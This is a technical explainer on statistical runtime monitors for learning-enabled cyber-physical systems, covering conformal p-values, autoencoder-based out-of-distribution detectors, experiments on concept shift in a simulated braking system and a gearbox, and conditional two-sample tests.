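| Unusual | 0.01 | 1.8 × 10⁸ | 19.0 | 15.0 | 45.1 |

The evidence from the third unusual image takes the sum past 40, but the formula adds it only when the next image arrives, so the alarm sounds 0.15 seconds after the first unusual image. With the allowance δ = 4, if all ten p-values are equal, the sum grows only when they are below about 0.09.

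Without a correction, a single reconstruction with a larger error than all 3,980 calibration images would get a p-value of zero, which makes M infinite and triggers an alarm. Counting the new example along with the calibration set prevents this. *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values* (Bates, Candès and colleagues, 2021) includes this correction in its definition of the p-value, so the smallest possible p-value is 1/3,981. One p-value this small and nine of 0.5 give an M of about 1, which does not trigger an alarm. If all ten are this small, ln M is about 49, and one image is enough for an alarm.

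### Other nonconformity scores

The reconstruction error weights all pixels equally, even those that hardly affect the prediction. In one normal drive in the 2020 experiments, the autoencoder could not accurately reproduce a speed limit sign, so the p-values fell as the car approached it, even though the sign has little to do with predicting the distance to the car ahead.

Cai and colleagues therefore tested a score that weights each pixel's error by its relevance to the prediction. They compute the weights by *layer-wise relevance propagation*, which works backwards from the prediction, dividing the credit for it among the inputs of each layer until it reaches the pixels. The 2021 version multiplies each squared error by the relevance r. The 2022 version multiplies the error by r before squaring and scales the weights to add up to 1.

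Suppose the squared error is 2 on the car ahead and 50 on a road sign, with relevance weights of 0.9 and 0.1 respectively. The plain score is 52, nearly all of it from the sign. The 2021 formula gives 0.9 × 2 + 0.1 × 50 = 6.8, and the 2022 formula gives 0.81 × 2 + 0.01 × 50 = 2.12. The car contributes more than the sign only in the 2022 version.

Relevance weighting has the side effect of raising the score near the end of a normal drive, because the car ahead then fills much of the image and more pixels become relevant. The p-values fell at this point in a normal run. The weighted monitor raised false alarms in 3 of 50 normal drives, while the unweighted one raised none.

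For classification, the 2022 paper adds a score based on the code alone. Training makes the codes of each class cluster together, and the centre of a class is the average code of its training examples. The score is the squared distance from the new code to the centre of the predicted class. If the centre is at (0, 0) and the new code is (3, 4), the score is 25. Cai and colleagues say this cannot work for regression, because the predicted distance is continuous and has no classes. But p(z|c) already supplies a centre for every predicted distance, so a similar score seems possible.

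Another 2021 monitor from the group uses an *adversarial autoencoder*. It replaces the divergence term with an extra network, the discriminator, which learns to distinguish the encoder's codes from random draws from a chosen distribution. The encoder learns to make the two indistinguishable. The encoder also predicts the class, which the decoder receives along with the code. In digit recognition, the decoder might receive "3" as the class and a code that describes the handwriting. One of this monitor's scores is the plain reconstruction error, and the other weights each pixel by how strongly a small change in it would affect the predicted class's score.

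Cai and Koutsoukos also tested *deep support vector data description*, which trains a network to map normal images close to a fixed point, without reconstructing them. An image's score is its squared distance from that point. Each image gives only one score, so the monitor combines the p-values of the last N images.

| Score | What it measures | How it uses the prediction at run time |
|---|---|---|
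| Reconstruction error | Pixel differences | Not directly, though the prediction shaped the code in training |
| Relevance-weighted error | Pixel differences, weighted | To set the weights |
| Distance to class centre | Position of the code | To choose the centre |
| Adversarial autoencoder, plain | Pixel differences | As an input to the decoder |
| Adversarial autoencoder, weighted | Pixel differences, weighted | As an input to the decoder and to set the weights |
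| Deep support vector data description | Distance from a fixed point | Not at all |

### Does the monitor use the output?

Cai and colleagues say their monitors use both the input and the output of the component. The network learns from true outputs in training, but at run time it has only the prediction in their place. Because the prediction is a function of the input, the proof for input-only monitors also applies to the network.

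According to the 2022 paper, the reconstruction score measures whether the input and the prediction together fit the training data. They still fit after a pure concept shift. For example, when the brakes wear, the stopping-distance predictor gives the same answers as before, and each pair of input and prediction looks as typical as it did in training.

The prediction can still make the monitor more sensitive to changes in the inputs. The clearest case is an attack simulated in *Detecting Adversarial Examples in Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems using Variational Autoencoder for Regression* (Cai, Li and Koutsoukos, 2020). The attack slightly changed the pixels of each image so that the network would predict a distance close to 100 m, even when the stopped car was near. In one run the error reached almost 20 m and the car crashed.

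The encoder gave an attacked image of a nearby car a code from the region for large distances. The decoder drew a distant car, which did not match the image, so the reconstruction error was large. In 100 normal and 100 attacked drives, the monitor detected every attack without a false alarm, after an average of one to nine images depending on the settings. But the experiment did not compare the monitor with a plain autoencoder, so it does not show how much the prediction contributed.

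This effect may also depend on the design. In the attack experiment, the regressor and the encoder share their first layers, so an image that misleads one is likely to mislead the other. The 2022 design has a separate predictor, trained first, so an attack could change the prediction but leave the code near the correct distance. The reconstruction would then look normal, but a score that measured the gap between the code and p(z|c) could detect the mismatch.

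The best direct comparison uses MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits. Cai and colleagues trained the 2022 monitor on six of the ten digits and tested whether it could recognise the other four as unfamiliar. Its AUROC was 0.878, compared with 0.723 for a plain autoencoder. Organising the code by class seems to help with unfamiliar classes. For coloured digits and photographs of house numbers, both monitors scored 1.000. In the braking experiments, according to the 2021 paper, there was no significant improvement over methods that use only the input.

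### Ten p-values from one image

The N p-values are not independent, because they all come from the same image, but the 2021 paper states that they are independent and uniformly distributed between 0 and 1. If they were, M would behave like a gambler's capital in a fair game, and Ville's inequality would limit false alarms on normal images.

Cai and Koutsoukos argue that the p-values are independent and uniform because the reconstructions are exchangeable, citing a theorem about exchangeable examples. But in the version that Fedorova and colleagues state, the theorem requires the whole sequence to be exchangeable and each new example to be ranked among all the earlier ones. Here the ten new scores are exchangeable only with each other, because they all come from one image, while each calibration score comes from a different image. If the shared image is hard to reconstruct, all ten errors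 tend to be large.

In the extreme case, the ten reconstructions are equally good, so all ten p-values are the same. For a normal image, that shared p-value is 0.01 or less about one time in 100. M then reaches 1.8 × 10⁸, which a gambler making fair bets would achieve at most once in 180 million attempts. M would also reach 20 on 11% of normal images, more than the 5% the guarantee allows.

Real reconstructions differ somewhat, so the true dependence is weaker than this, but the MNIST results suggest it is still strong. The 2022 monitor's AUROC for unfamiliar digits was 0.852 with one reconstruction per image and 0.878 with ten. A simple model with normally distributed scores predicts that ten would give an AUROC above 0.99 if each reconstruction added independent evidence of the same strength.

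The p-values also share a calibration set, which makes them dependent even for different images, as *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* notes. Bates and colleagues prove that the correlation between two such p-values is 1/(n + 2) for n calibration examples, which is only 0.00025 for the braking monitor. Even a correlation this small matters if a test pools thousands of p-values. *Fisher's method*, which combines p-values by adding their logarithms, should raise false alarms 5% of the time at its usual setting, but Bates and colleagues find that the rate approaches 20.5% when there are three times as many new examples as calibration examples. The braking system would collect that many images in ten minutes. However, its monitor combines only ten p-values at a time, so the shared image is a bigger problem than the shared calibration set.

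The support vector monitor combines the p-values of successive images, which avoids the dependence among p-values from one image but introduces dependence between images. Cai and Koutsoukos acknowledge that these p-values are not guaranteed to be independent and treat exchangeability within a short window as an approximation. *CODiT* (2022), a later monitor for time-series data, uses Fisher's method to combine several p-values of one input, and its theorem also assumes that they are independent. *Conformal Anomaly Detection in Python* (2026), which describes a software package for such tests, restricts the guarantee to bets that remain fair given everything seen so far. Ten p-values from one image don't meet this condition, because if nine are small, the tenth is more likely to be small too.

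In 2022, Cai and colleagues no longer state the independence claim and say only that many small p-values suggest an unusual input, but they keep the same martingale, allowance and threshold. Those settings were chosen by experiment and have varied widely. With N = 10, δ and τ were 6 and 156 in one 2020 test, 12 and 80 in the attack experiment, and 4 and 40 in 2021.

The unweighted monitor raised no false alarms in 50 normal drives in 2021. Even if the drives were independent, the true false-alarm rate could be as high as about 6% per drive, at 95% confidence. If each drive lasted about seven seconds, like the run described earlier, the 50 drives totaled less than six minutes.

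Some ways of combining the ten results remain valid when the results are dependent. Vovk and Wang (2019), in *E-values*, show that multiplying the results of bets requires independence or a similar condition, but averaging them is always valid. If the mixture is applied to each p-value separately, ten p-values of 0.01 give an average of about 4.5 rather than 180 million. *Hypothesis testing with e-values* (2024) covers the similar case of p-values from repeated random splits of the same data. Twice the average of the p-values is itself a valid p-value, which in this example is 0.02.

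An even simpler method is to average the ten scores and compute one p-value, which the adversarial autoencoder paper offers as an alternative to the martingale. As described, this method compares an average of ten scores with calibration scores from single reconstructions. The p-value would have the usual guarantee if each calibration score were also an average of ten. The martingale was expected to perform better, but in the paper's 12 comparisons the two methods' AUROCs never differed by more than 0.011.

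These corrections apply to one image at a time. Successive images from a moving car are dependent, so the CUSUM's false-alarm rate would still have to come from experiments. The settings would also need to change, because the natural logarithm of 4.5 is 1.5, and with an allowance of 4 the sum would stay at zero.

### Is it fast enough?

A new image arrives every 50 milliseconds, and the monitor should process each one before the next arrives. The table gives median times in milliseconds.

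| Monitor | N = 5 | N = 10 | N = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain autoencoder, 2020 | 18.7 | 37.4 | 75.2 |
| Output-conditioned autoencoder, 2020 | 19.0 | 38.0 | 76.5 |
| Output-conditioned autoencoder, 2021 | 12.0 | 21.0 | 42.8 |
| The same with relevance weighting, 2021 | 16.3 | 26.7 | 48.0 |
| Deep support vector data description, 2020 | 2.2 | 2.2 | 2.2 |

The autoencoders' times grow in proportion to N because the network runs once for every reconstruction. The support vector monitor runs its network once per image, regardless of N. The adversarial autoencoder takes 21 to 24 milliseconds on digit images with N = 10. The 2020 and 2021 experiments ran on different desktop computers, so the improvement between those years does not show that the newer method is more efficient.

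All the monitors meet the 50-millisecond limit with N = 10. With N = 20, both 2020 autoencoders exceed it, although the papers describe their execution times as much shorter than the limit. The 2021 monitor with relevance weighting has a median time just under the limit, but its slowest run took 54.8 milliseconds. These times come from desktop computers with graphics cards, and a car's onboard computer might be slower.

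## What have experiments on label concept shift shown?

Researchers at Vanderbilt have tested monitors for label concept shift on the simulated braking system and on recordings from a gearbox. The monitors detected every shifted braking run, but on the gearbox they did only somewhat better than chance. Neither test shows that a monitor can detect a change in the relation between inputs and true outputs, because both tests also changed the inputs.

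### The double-size vehicle

For the braking test, Cai and colleagues used the output-conditioned autoencoder and doubled the size of the vehicle ahead. The table shows the results alongside those for the other two shifts they tested. The ranges cover results with 5, 10 and 20 reconstructions per image.

| Shift | Score | Missed shifts, out of 50 | False alarms, out of 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covariate shift: heavier rain | Reconstruction error | 0 | 0 |
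| | Relevance-weighted error | 0 | 3–4 |
| Label shift: no training images from 15 to 45 m | Reconstruction error | 11–14 | Not given |
| | Relevance-weighted error | 2–3 | Not given |
| Label concept shift: double-size vehicle | Reconstruction error | 0 | 0 |
| | Relevance-weighted error | 0 | 3–4 |

The false-alarm counts for rain and for the large vehicle are identical at every setting, so they probably come from the same 50 normal drives. The 2022 paper gives the same counts for 5 and 10 reconstructions, which suggests that it reports the same experiment rather than a replication. The 2021 text mentions 100 drives with the large vehicle, but its table and the 2022 paper both list 50. With no misses in 50 drives, the true miss rate could still be about 6%.

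An alarm at any point in the drive counts as a detection, which is lenient here because the distance error was largest at the start. Cai and colleagues observe that relevance weighting gave an earlier alarm, but they don't report average delays. They also didn't test an unusually small vehicle, which is probably the more dangerous case.

The label shift was the hardest to detect. The network made large errors at the distances missing from its training data, yet the unweighted monitor raised no alarm in about a quarter of the drives. This may be because a car at 30 m looks like something between a car at 14 m and one at 46 m, so the autoencoder can reconstruct it fairly well without training on images of cars at that distance.

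Relevance weighting reduced these misses to two or three. Its effect on false alarms is unknown because every full approach to the vehicle passes through the missing distances, leaving no normal drives for comparison. In the other two tests, weighting prevented no misses and added false alarms.

### The gearbox

The gearbox recordings come from a 2009 data competition on fault diagnosis. Sensors measured the vibration of a healthy gearbox and of gearboxes with five kinds of damage, such as a chipped tooth or a bent shaft, at five speeds and under two loads. The learned component identifies a gearbox's condition from its vibration. Cai and colleagues trained it on the low-load recordings and tested it on the high-load ones, where its accuracy fell from 99.1% to 60.5%.

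| Monitor | Score | AUROC for high load |
|---|---|---|
| Variational autoencoder, 2022 | Reconstruction error | 0.581 |
| | Distance to class centre | 0.698 |
| Adversarial autoencoder, 2021 | Reconstruction error | 0.682–0.693 |
| | Weighted reconstruction error | 0.674–0.681 |

The ranges for the adversarial autoencoder cover two ways of combining ten reconstructions. In their paper on this autoencoder, Cai and colleagues report that the component's accuracy was 96.3% under low load but don't report it under high load.

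These AUROCs are low for a safety monitor. If the scores are normally distributed with equal spread, an AUROC of 0.698 means that a threshold with a 5% false-alarm rate detects only 18% of the high-load samples. At 0.581, it detects 9%. Using ten codes per sample instead of one raised each of the 2022 figures by only 0.008.

A monitor on a running gearbox could do better by combining many samples, since a high load usually lasts for a while. Under the same assumptions, averaging the scores of 20 independent samples would raise the AUROC from 0.698 to 0.99, and raising it from 0.581 to 0.99 would take about 130 samples. However, successive samples from one gearbox are not independent, and neither paper tests combining them.

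The fall in accuracy may also overstate the effect of the load. In *Domain Adaptation for Structural Health Monitoring*, Ozdagli and Koutsoukos (2020) used the same recordings and found a similar fall, from 97.5% to 64.3%. They cut the recordings into 15-millisecond samples that overlap by 80%, then set aside one sample in five for testing. If they chose the test samples at random, most low-load test samples contain much of the same vibration as a training sample, while the high-load samples do not. Accuracy on a new low-load recording might then also be below 97.5%. The two later papers do not describe how they separated training from test samples.

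### Did the monitors detect a changed relation?

All of these monitors compute their alarms only from the inputs. The unweighted one raised an alarm in all 50 drives with the large vehicle and in none of the 50 normal drives, so the images must have changed. Likewise, an AUROC clearly above 0.5 for the gearbox means that the vibrations changed. An input-only monitor's success in such a test is therefore evidence that the test did not isolate the changed relation.

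The double-size vehicle may not even have changed the relation between image and distance, if other cues still revealed the true distance. A single image offers at least two ways to estimate the distance to a vehicle on a flat road, which van Dijk and de Croon (2019), in *How do neural networks see depth in single images?*, write as

Z = fH/h and Z = fY/y

Z is the distance and f is the camera's focal length in pixels. In the first formula, H is the vehicle's true height and h is its height in the image. In the second, Y is the camera's height above the road, and y is the distance in the image from the horizon down to the point where the vehicle touches the road. The table is based on an assumed focal length of 800 pixels, a normal vehicle height of 1.5 m and a normal camera height of 1.5 m above the road.

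| Scene | True distance | Vehicle's height in the image | Contact point below the horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal vehicle | 20 m | 60 pixels | 60 pixels |
| Normal vehicle | 40 m | 30 pixels | 30 pixels |
| Double-size vehicle | 40 m | 60 pixels | 30 pixels |
| Double-size vehicle, camera at 3 m | 40 m | 60 pixels | 60 pixels |

The double-size vehicle at 40 m is as tall in the image as a normal one at 20 m, but it touches the road where any vehicle at 40 m would. The correct distance can therefore still be inferred from the image, as in a covariate shift. The combination of 60 and 30 pixels is new, so an input-only monitor could detect it.

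Some networks might not have made the error. Van Dijk and de Croon pasted cars into street photographs and varied their size and position to simulate distances up to three times greater. When they changed only the position, MonoDepth, the network they studied, still estimated the distance, though its estimates were slightly too high and varied more. When they changed only the size, its estimate stayed the same. A network like this would probably have estimated the distance to the double-size vehicle correctly. The braking network greatly underestimated it, so it must have relied at least partly on size.

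Ozdagli and Koutsoukos assume in their problem statement that the two gearbox loads differ both in the distribution of the vibrations and in the relation between vibration and damage. They do not measure either difference separately.

### Did using the output help?

In their 2021 braking paper, Cai and colleagues found no significant benefit from using the output, but their table doesn't include an input-only monitor, so readers can't check how close the comparison was. They add that they should design another experiment to demonstrate the benefit. Their paper on the adversarial autoencoder also leaves this to future work.

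In the 2022 paper's MNIST comparison, the method that used the output did better than the plain autoencoder, but the test concerns label shift because the unfamiliar digits were absent from training. Cai and colleagues attribute the improvement to the output, but their network also learned from the true labels during training, unlike the plain autoencoder. The improvement may come from those labels rather than from using the prediction at run time.

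The experiments did not include a plain autoencoder on the gearbox, where the result would have concerned label concept shift. The distance to the class centre, which depends on the predicted class, outperformed the reconstruction error there. But this distance is also computed from the code instead of the reconstructed input, so its advantage may not come from using the predicted class. A fairer baseline would be the distance from the code to the nearest class centre, whatever the predicted class. On MNIST, the distance to the class centre had no advantage over the reconstruction error, with an AUROC of 0.870 against 0.878.

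### An experiment that would isolate the shift

An experiment that isolates label concept shift must keep the input distribution the same and change the true outputs. This is physically possible with a single camera because, as *Monocular Depth Estimation from a Single Image* (2026) notes, scenes of different sizes can produce identical images. The last row of the table above is an example. The double-size vehicle at 40 m matches a normal one at 20 m if the camera is also twice as high and everything else in view, such as lane markings and buildings, is twice as large.

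Doubling every scene would also change the distribution of distances. To keep that fixed, half of the test scenes can be double-size and half can be half-size:

| Data | Scene | Image | Predicted distance | True distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training | Normal size | A | 20 m | 20 m |
| Training | Normal size | B | 40 m | 40 m |
| Test | Double size | A | 20 m | 40 m |
| Test | Half size | B | 40 m | 20 m |

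If images A and B are equally common in both sets, P(x) and P(y) stay the same, but P(x|y) and P(y|x) are reversed and every prediction is wrong by 20 m. In practice, A and B would be large groups of images with the same mix of weather and backgrounds in training and testing.

The experiment should use one image per drive, because motion across several images would reveal the shift. When a car approaches a double-size scene at its normal speed, the scene grows in the images as if the car were moving at half that speed.

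At least three monitors should run on these images:

- A plain autoencoder serves as the input-only baseline. It should raise alarms only at its false-alarm rate. If it raises more, the images do not really match, perhaps because the simulator draws large surfaces differently.
- The output-conditioned autoencoder should also stay at its false-alarm rate.
- A monitor that receives the true distances should detect the shift. It could track the prediction error or use the label-conditional martingale that Vovk proposes for changes in P(x|y).

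The results for the autoencoders follow from the proof, so the experiment would mainly check the matching and measure how many true distances the third monitor needs. If every image were shifted, one true distance would nearly be enough, because the error would be 20 m, compared with the braking network's usual 0.06 m. A harder version would shift only some of the images. If one in 20 were shifted, the monitor would need 20 true distances on average to detect the first large error.

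Testing whether using the output helps requires images that match only partly. An experimenter could keep the double-size vehicle at 40 m and raise the camera in steps from 1.5 to 3 m. At 2.25 m, the contact point is 45 pixels below the horizon, halfway to a perfect match. Using the output helps if the output-conditioned monitor still detects the shift at heights where the plain autoencoder, set to the same false-alarm rate, no longer does. This would be one way to run the further experiment that Cai and colleagues call for.

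On a real car, changing the camera lens is easier than rebuilding the road. *Metric3D* (2023) shows that an object appears equally large if both the focal length and the distance double. For a whole scene, according to the equation in *Adapting Monocular Depth Estimation in Novel Scenes through Disparity Refinement* (2026), the two images are identical only if the scene is also stretched in depth by the same factor. Through the longer lens, a normal car would therefore look too short from front to back, though the difference may be small when the camera sees mostly the rear of the car. A repair shop could accidentally cause this shift by fitting the wrong camera.

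Vibrations cannot be rescaled like this, but an experimenter could select low-load and high-load samples that a classifier cannot tell apart. Ozdagli and Koutsoukos took a related approach, using labelled low-load samples and unlabelled high-load ones to train a network to find features that identify the damage but not the load. With these features, accuracy under high load rose from 64.3% to 71.8%, still far below the 97.6% under low load. If the features really contained no information about the load, the remaining gap would be good evidence of a changed relation, but the paper does not report how much information remained.

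### Has anyone run such an experiment?

As of December 2026, no one appears to have published an experiment that isolates label concept shift in a learning-enabled cyber-physical system. The abstract of Cai's dissertation, *Out-of-Distribution Detection in Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems* (2022), lists the autoencoder methods and another model for time series, but no such experiment.

The closest later work is *Diagnostic Runtime Monitoring with Martingales* (Hindy, Luo and colleagues, 2024), which simulated an aircraft that steers along a runway by camera. It ran one monitor on the images and another on the estimated position and heading relative to the centre line. Each monitor trains a network to tell older observations from newer ones, which should be impossible if nothing has changed. A test martingale grows when the network is right more often than chance, and the monitor raises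 an alarm when the martingale reaches 100.

When Hindy and colleagues added noise to the images, their method raised an alarm after 15 observations on average, compared with 38 for a conformal martingale. When they moved the aircraft to an unfamiliar airport, the averages were 22 and 63. Neither method raised a false alarm in 100 trials without a shift. The results were similar on a real robot that floats on a smooth table to imitate weightlessness.

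Both changes altered the images, and neither monitor received true positions. In another test by Hindy and colleagues, noise in the images eventually set off the output monitor too, as expected, because the outputs are computed from the images. They acknowledge that their shifts do not fit cleanly into the standard categories. With matched images, neither monitor could detect the change.

The gap exists partly because monitors are usually tested by changing the inputs. According to *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions* (2024), most papers on distribution shift add disturbances to test images or simulate different weather and light. Some researchers are also moving away from detecting shifts altogether. Lin and Lee (2025), for example, argue in *Monitor and Recover* for monitoring safety instead.

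Researchers have used only general machine-learning data in experiments that change the relation between inputs and labels while keeping the inputs fixed. Sanderink, for example, shuffled image labels. González and colleagues also include a concept shift that leaves P(x) unchanged, though it changes P(y). They study how well algorithms estimate the share of each class in a new dataset, not how well monitors detect a shift. They know of no such algorithm designed for concept shift, and they expect any solution to need retraining after the change, possibly on new labelled examples.

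## How can two sets of labelled data be tested for a changed relation?

An engineer with labelled examples from before and after deployment can test directly whether the relation between inputs and true outputs has changed. If the inputs have the same distribution in both sets, an ordinary statistical test can reveal a concept shift, even when the inputs are camera images. If the input distribution may also have changed, every test needs further assumptions.

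### When the inputs keep their distribution

P(x, y) equals P(x)P(y|x), so if P(x) is the same in both sets, any difference between the joint distributions must come from P(y|x). As Zheng, Wang and colleagues (2025) point out in *A Conditional Distribution Equality Testing Framework using Deep Generative Learning*, the problem then reduces to an ordinary two-sample test on the pairs (x, y). One such test trains a classifier to tell earlier pairs from later ones, much as Hindy and colleagues' monitor does with images alone, and then checks whether the classifier beats chance on pairs it was not trained on.

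A *permutation test* shows whether a difference is larger than chance would produce. It pools the two sets, redivides the pool in every possible way (or in many random ways), and counts how often the new groups differ at least as much as the real ones. Suppose a car brakes with the same mix of speeds and pedal pressures before and after deployment, and stops in 38, 40, 41 and 43 m before and in 51, 54, 55 and 58 m after. There are 70 ways to divide the eight stops into two groups of four, and only the actual one makes the second group's average this much longer, so the p-value is 1/70, or 0.014. If the stops are independent, this p-value is valid whatever the distribution of stopping distances. It covers only one comparison, so an engineer who wants to repeat the test every day needs a sequential test instead.

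The example used only the stopping distances, not the inputs. This works because P(y) is the average of P(y|x) weighted by P(x), so when P(x) is fixed, a change in P(y) proves that P(y|x) has changed, which is a concept shift. *Semi-Supervised Hypothesis Testing by Betting on Predictions* (2026) uses the same reasoning. A workshop could therefore use a log of stopping distances without matching each one to a speed and a pressure.

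The converse is false, because P(y|x) can change while P(y) stays the same, as with the reversed wiring of the valve sensor. A less extreme case is a sensor with automatic gain control, which rescales its readings to keep their spread constant. Suppose the reading x and the true value y both follow a standard normal distribution with a correlation of 0.9, and the component predicts 0.9x. The sensor then becomes noisier and the correlation falls to 0.3. The mean squared error rises from 0.19 to 1.27, but the separate distributions of x and y do not change, so only a test that uses x and y together can detect the shift.

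*Beyond Marginal Monitoring* (2026) applied several two-sample tests to 20 artificial data streams in which P(x) stays the same and P(y|x) changes. Tests based on kernels or on projections of the pair (x, y) detected the shift in all five families of streams. Another test cannot detect a change in the dependence between x and y alone, so it had no power in some families.

All of this depends on P(x) being the same in both sets. If drivers brake from 82 km/h on average instead of 80, stopping distances grow by about 5%, and anyone relying on a test on P(y) would wrongly conclude that the brakes had changed. A test that finds no difference in P(x) doesn't prove that there is none, so the comparison should be designed to keep P(x) the same. For example, a workshop could repeat the same scripted braking manoeuvres at every service.

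The argument also works with x and y exchanged. If an experimenter fixes the mix of true outputs, any difference in the joint distribution is a label concept shift.

### Why the general problem is hard

If the engineer cannot control the inputs, a difference between the two sets of pairs no longer proves that P(y|x) has changed. The engineer has to compare outputs at the same input, but a continuous input, such as speed, has zero probability of taking exactly the same value in both sets.

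Lee, Cha and Kim (2026), in *General Frameworks for Conditional Two-Sample Testing*, prove that no test can reliably detect a change in P(y|x) without assumptions about the distributions. Suppose a test receives two independent samples of any size from continuous distributions, and its false-alarm rate is at most α for every pair of distributions with the same P(y|x). Then its detection rate is also at most α for every pair with different P(y|x). With α = 5%, the test detects even a drastic concept shift at most 5% of the time. This limit does not apply to ordinary two-sample testing, where a permutation test controls false alarms for all distributions and can still have a high detection rate.

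The proof builds on a result about conditional independence. If W records which set an example belongs to, then P(y|x) is the same in both sets exactly when y and W are independent given x. Shah and Peters (2019) showed in *The Hardness of Conditional Independence Testing and the Generalised Covariance Measure* that if a test of conditional independence controls false alarms for all continuous distributions, it has no power against any alternative. Lee and colleagues had to adapt the argument because Shah and Peters assume that W is random, whereas the sizes of two given data sets are fixed.

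A changed relation can be hard to distinguish from a fixed rule that depends on an unchecked detail of the input. In one case, the brakes have worn, so the stopping distance is longer at every speed. In another, the stopping distance is short if the twentieth decimal digit of the speed is even and long if it is odd. This rule never changes, but that digit is even for almost all speeds before deployment and odd for almost all speeds afterwards. Only the first case contains a concept shift, but a test that does not check the twentieth digit cannot distinguish the data from the two cases. If such a test rarely raises a false alarm in the second case, it must also rarely raise an alarm in the first. Checking the twentieth digit does not help, because the rule could depend on the thousandth instead.

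Someone who knew which digit to check could easily tell the two worlds apart, and Shah and Peters show that some alternatives have a total-variation distance of at least 1/24 from every distribution with conditional independence. But no single test can check every digit. *Minimax Optimal Conditional Independence Testing* (Neykov, Balakrishnan and Wasserman, 2020) gives another proof, which shows that moving the data points by an arbitrarily small distance can turn any continuous distribution of bounded data into one with conditional independence.

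The second world is absurd, and ruling it out makes testing possible. There are several ways to do so:

- If x can take only a few values, it has no distant digits in which to hide a difference.
- If P(y|x) changes smoothly with x, the stopping distance cannot jump when the twentieth digit changes.
- If the engineer knows the *density ratio*, which says how much more common each input has become, then the switch from even to odd digits is no longer hidden.

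### Conditioning on labels instead of images

If the conditioning variable takes finitely many values, an engineer can split the data by value and run an ordinary two-sample test in each group. This makes label concept shift easy to test for in a classification problem. For the gearbox, the engineer would compare the vibrations before and after deployment separately for each of the six conditions. If each test has a significance level of 0.05/6, or 0.0083, the probability of any false alarm is at most 5%, whatever the distribution of the vibrations. If both sets have equal numbers of recordings for each condition, a permutation test needs at least five per condition from each set. With four, there are only 70 ways to divide the recordings, so the p-value cannot be lower than 0.014.

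These tests only compare recordings of the same condition, so a change in how common each type of damage is does not affect them. They also remain valid for high-dimensional sensor data. A classifier or any other summary can measure the difference between the two groups of recordings, and a poor choice reduces the tests' power but does not cause more false alarms.

Testing for concept shift in a camera-based component would mean conditioning on the image. Even a greyscale image of 100 by 100 pixels has about 10^24,000 possible values, so in practice no image appears in both sets. Conditioning on the label is much easier because there are only a handful of labels.

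The easier test, which conditions on the true output, is also less specific. It will raise an alarm for heavier rain, because rain changes P(x|y) as well as P(x). One remedy is to condition on a recorded weather category as well as the label. The test then compares only images with the same label and the same kind of weather, and the conditioning variable still takes finitely many values.

### Hu and Lei's weighted ranks

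Hu and Lei (2024), in *A Two-Sample Conditional Distribution Test Using Conformal Prediction and Weighted Rank Sum*, developed a test for a change in P(y|x) that allows for a change in P(x). It extends the conformal p-value by weighting each example to compensate for the change in P(x).

The test needs two functions. One is the density ratio, g(x) = f₂(x)/f₁(x), where f₁ and f₂ are the densities of the inputs before and after deployment. If braking from 120 km/h has become three times as common, g is 3 there. The other is the score,

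V(x, y) = f₁(y|x) / f₂(y|x)

which says how much better the old relation explains an output than the new one does. If the relation has changed, examples from after deployment tend to have low scores.

Hu and Lei estimate both functions with classifiers. They train one to tell the two sets apart from the inputs alone. If the sets are equally large and the classifier gives a 75% probability that an input comes from the later set, the estimate of g is 0.75/0.25 = 3. They train a second classifier to do the same from the pairs (x, y), then divide one estimated ratio by the other to get V. The first classifier doesn't need true outputs, so an engineer can train it on unlabelled inputs and keep the scarce labelled examples for the second.

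The test then ranks one later example among m earlier ones. In this made-up case, m is 4:

| Example | g(x) | Weight | Score V |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier stop A | 2 | 0.33 | 0.6 |
| Earlier stop B | 1 | 0.17 | 1.1 |
| Earlier stop C | 1 | 0.17 | 1.8 |
| Earlier stop D | 0.5 | 0.08 | 2.5 |
| Later stop | 1.5 | 0.25 | 0.9 |

Each weight is the example's g(x) divided by the total, which is 6. Only stop A scores lower than the later stop, so the weighted rank is stop A's weight, 0.33, plus a random fraction of the later stop's weight, 0.25. If that fraction is 0.4, the rank is U = 0.33 + 0.4 × 0.25 = 0.43. Without weights, the rank would be 0.28, because stop A would count no more than the others even though its speed has become twice as common.

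To see why the weights are correct, suppose someone shuffles the five stops and hides which one came later. If the relation has not changed, each stop's probability of being the later one is proportional to its g(x), so U is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, whatever function serves as the score. If the relation has changed, the best score lowers the average of U below one half. The gap corresponds to the average total-variation distance between the old and new conditional distributions, according to *De-Biased Two-Sample U-Statistics With Application To Conditional Distribution Testing* (2024).

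The test repeats this for K later examples, each with its own batch of earlier ones, and computes

T = √(12K) × (1/2 − average of U)

The factor 12 appears because a uniform variable has a variance of 1/12. When nothing has changed, T approximately follows a standard normal distribution, so the test raises an alarm at the 5% level if T is at least 1.645. With K = 100 and an average rank of 0.42, T is 34.6 × 0.08 = 2.8, so the test raises an alarm.

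A poor estimate of V reduces the test's power but causes no false alarms, while a poor estimate of g can make the test invalid. Hu and Lei's simulations show this difference. In one, the output is a linear function of five inputs plus noise, the inputs have different averages in the two sets, and the concept shift adds half a standard deviation of noise to every output. The table gives results from 1,000 repetitions with m = 50.

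| Later examples | False alarms, logistic regression | Detections, logistic regression | False alarms, random forest | False alarms, random forest with the true g |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 5.4% | 75.0% | 21.5% | 3.9% |
| 500 | 6.5% | 97.8% | 41.7% | 5.5% |
| 1,000 | 4.9% | 100% | 69.0% | 4.7% |
| 5,000 | 5.7% | 100% | 100% | 5.6% |

Logistic regression has the right form for this problem and works well. A random forest, which combines many decision trees, estimates probabilities poorly here, and its false alarm rate rises with more data. The extra data improve its estimate of g, but they also increase the number of ranks, which makes the test sensitive to smaller errors in the weights. When Hu and Lei supplied the true g and used the forest only for the score, the false alarm rate returned to about 5%.

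The test also needs many earlier examples. With 200 later examples and m = 50, it used about 2,060 earlier ones. A deployed system may well have that many in its training data, but if the score depends on the component's errors, the engineer should use examples the component was not trained on.

The test closest to physical sensor data used 1,503 measurements of noise from NASA airfoils. Hu and Lei split them by air speed, removed speed from the inputs, and tested whether the relation between the other four inputs and the noise differed between slow and fast air. With logistic regression and m = 2, the typical p-value was 0.003, and with a neural network it was 0.495. The conclusion therefore depended on the choice of classifier even with only four inputs, and it is not known which result is correct. Hu and Lei trust the neural network more because it told the two sets of inputs apart with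 an error of 9%, compared with 33% for logistic regression. But such a low error also means the two sets hardly overlap, which leaves few comparable measurements and little power to find a difference.

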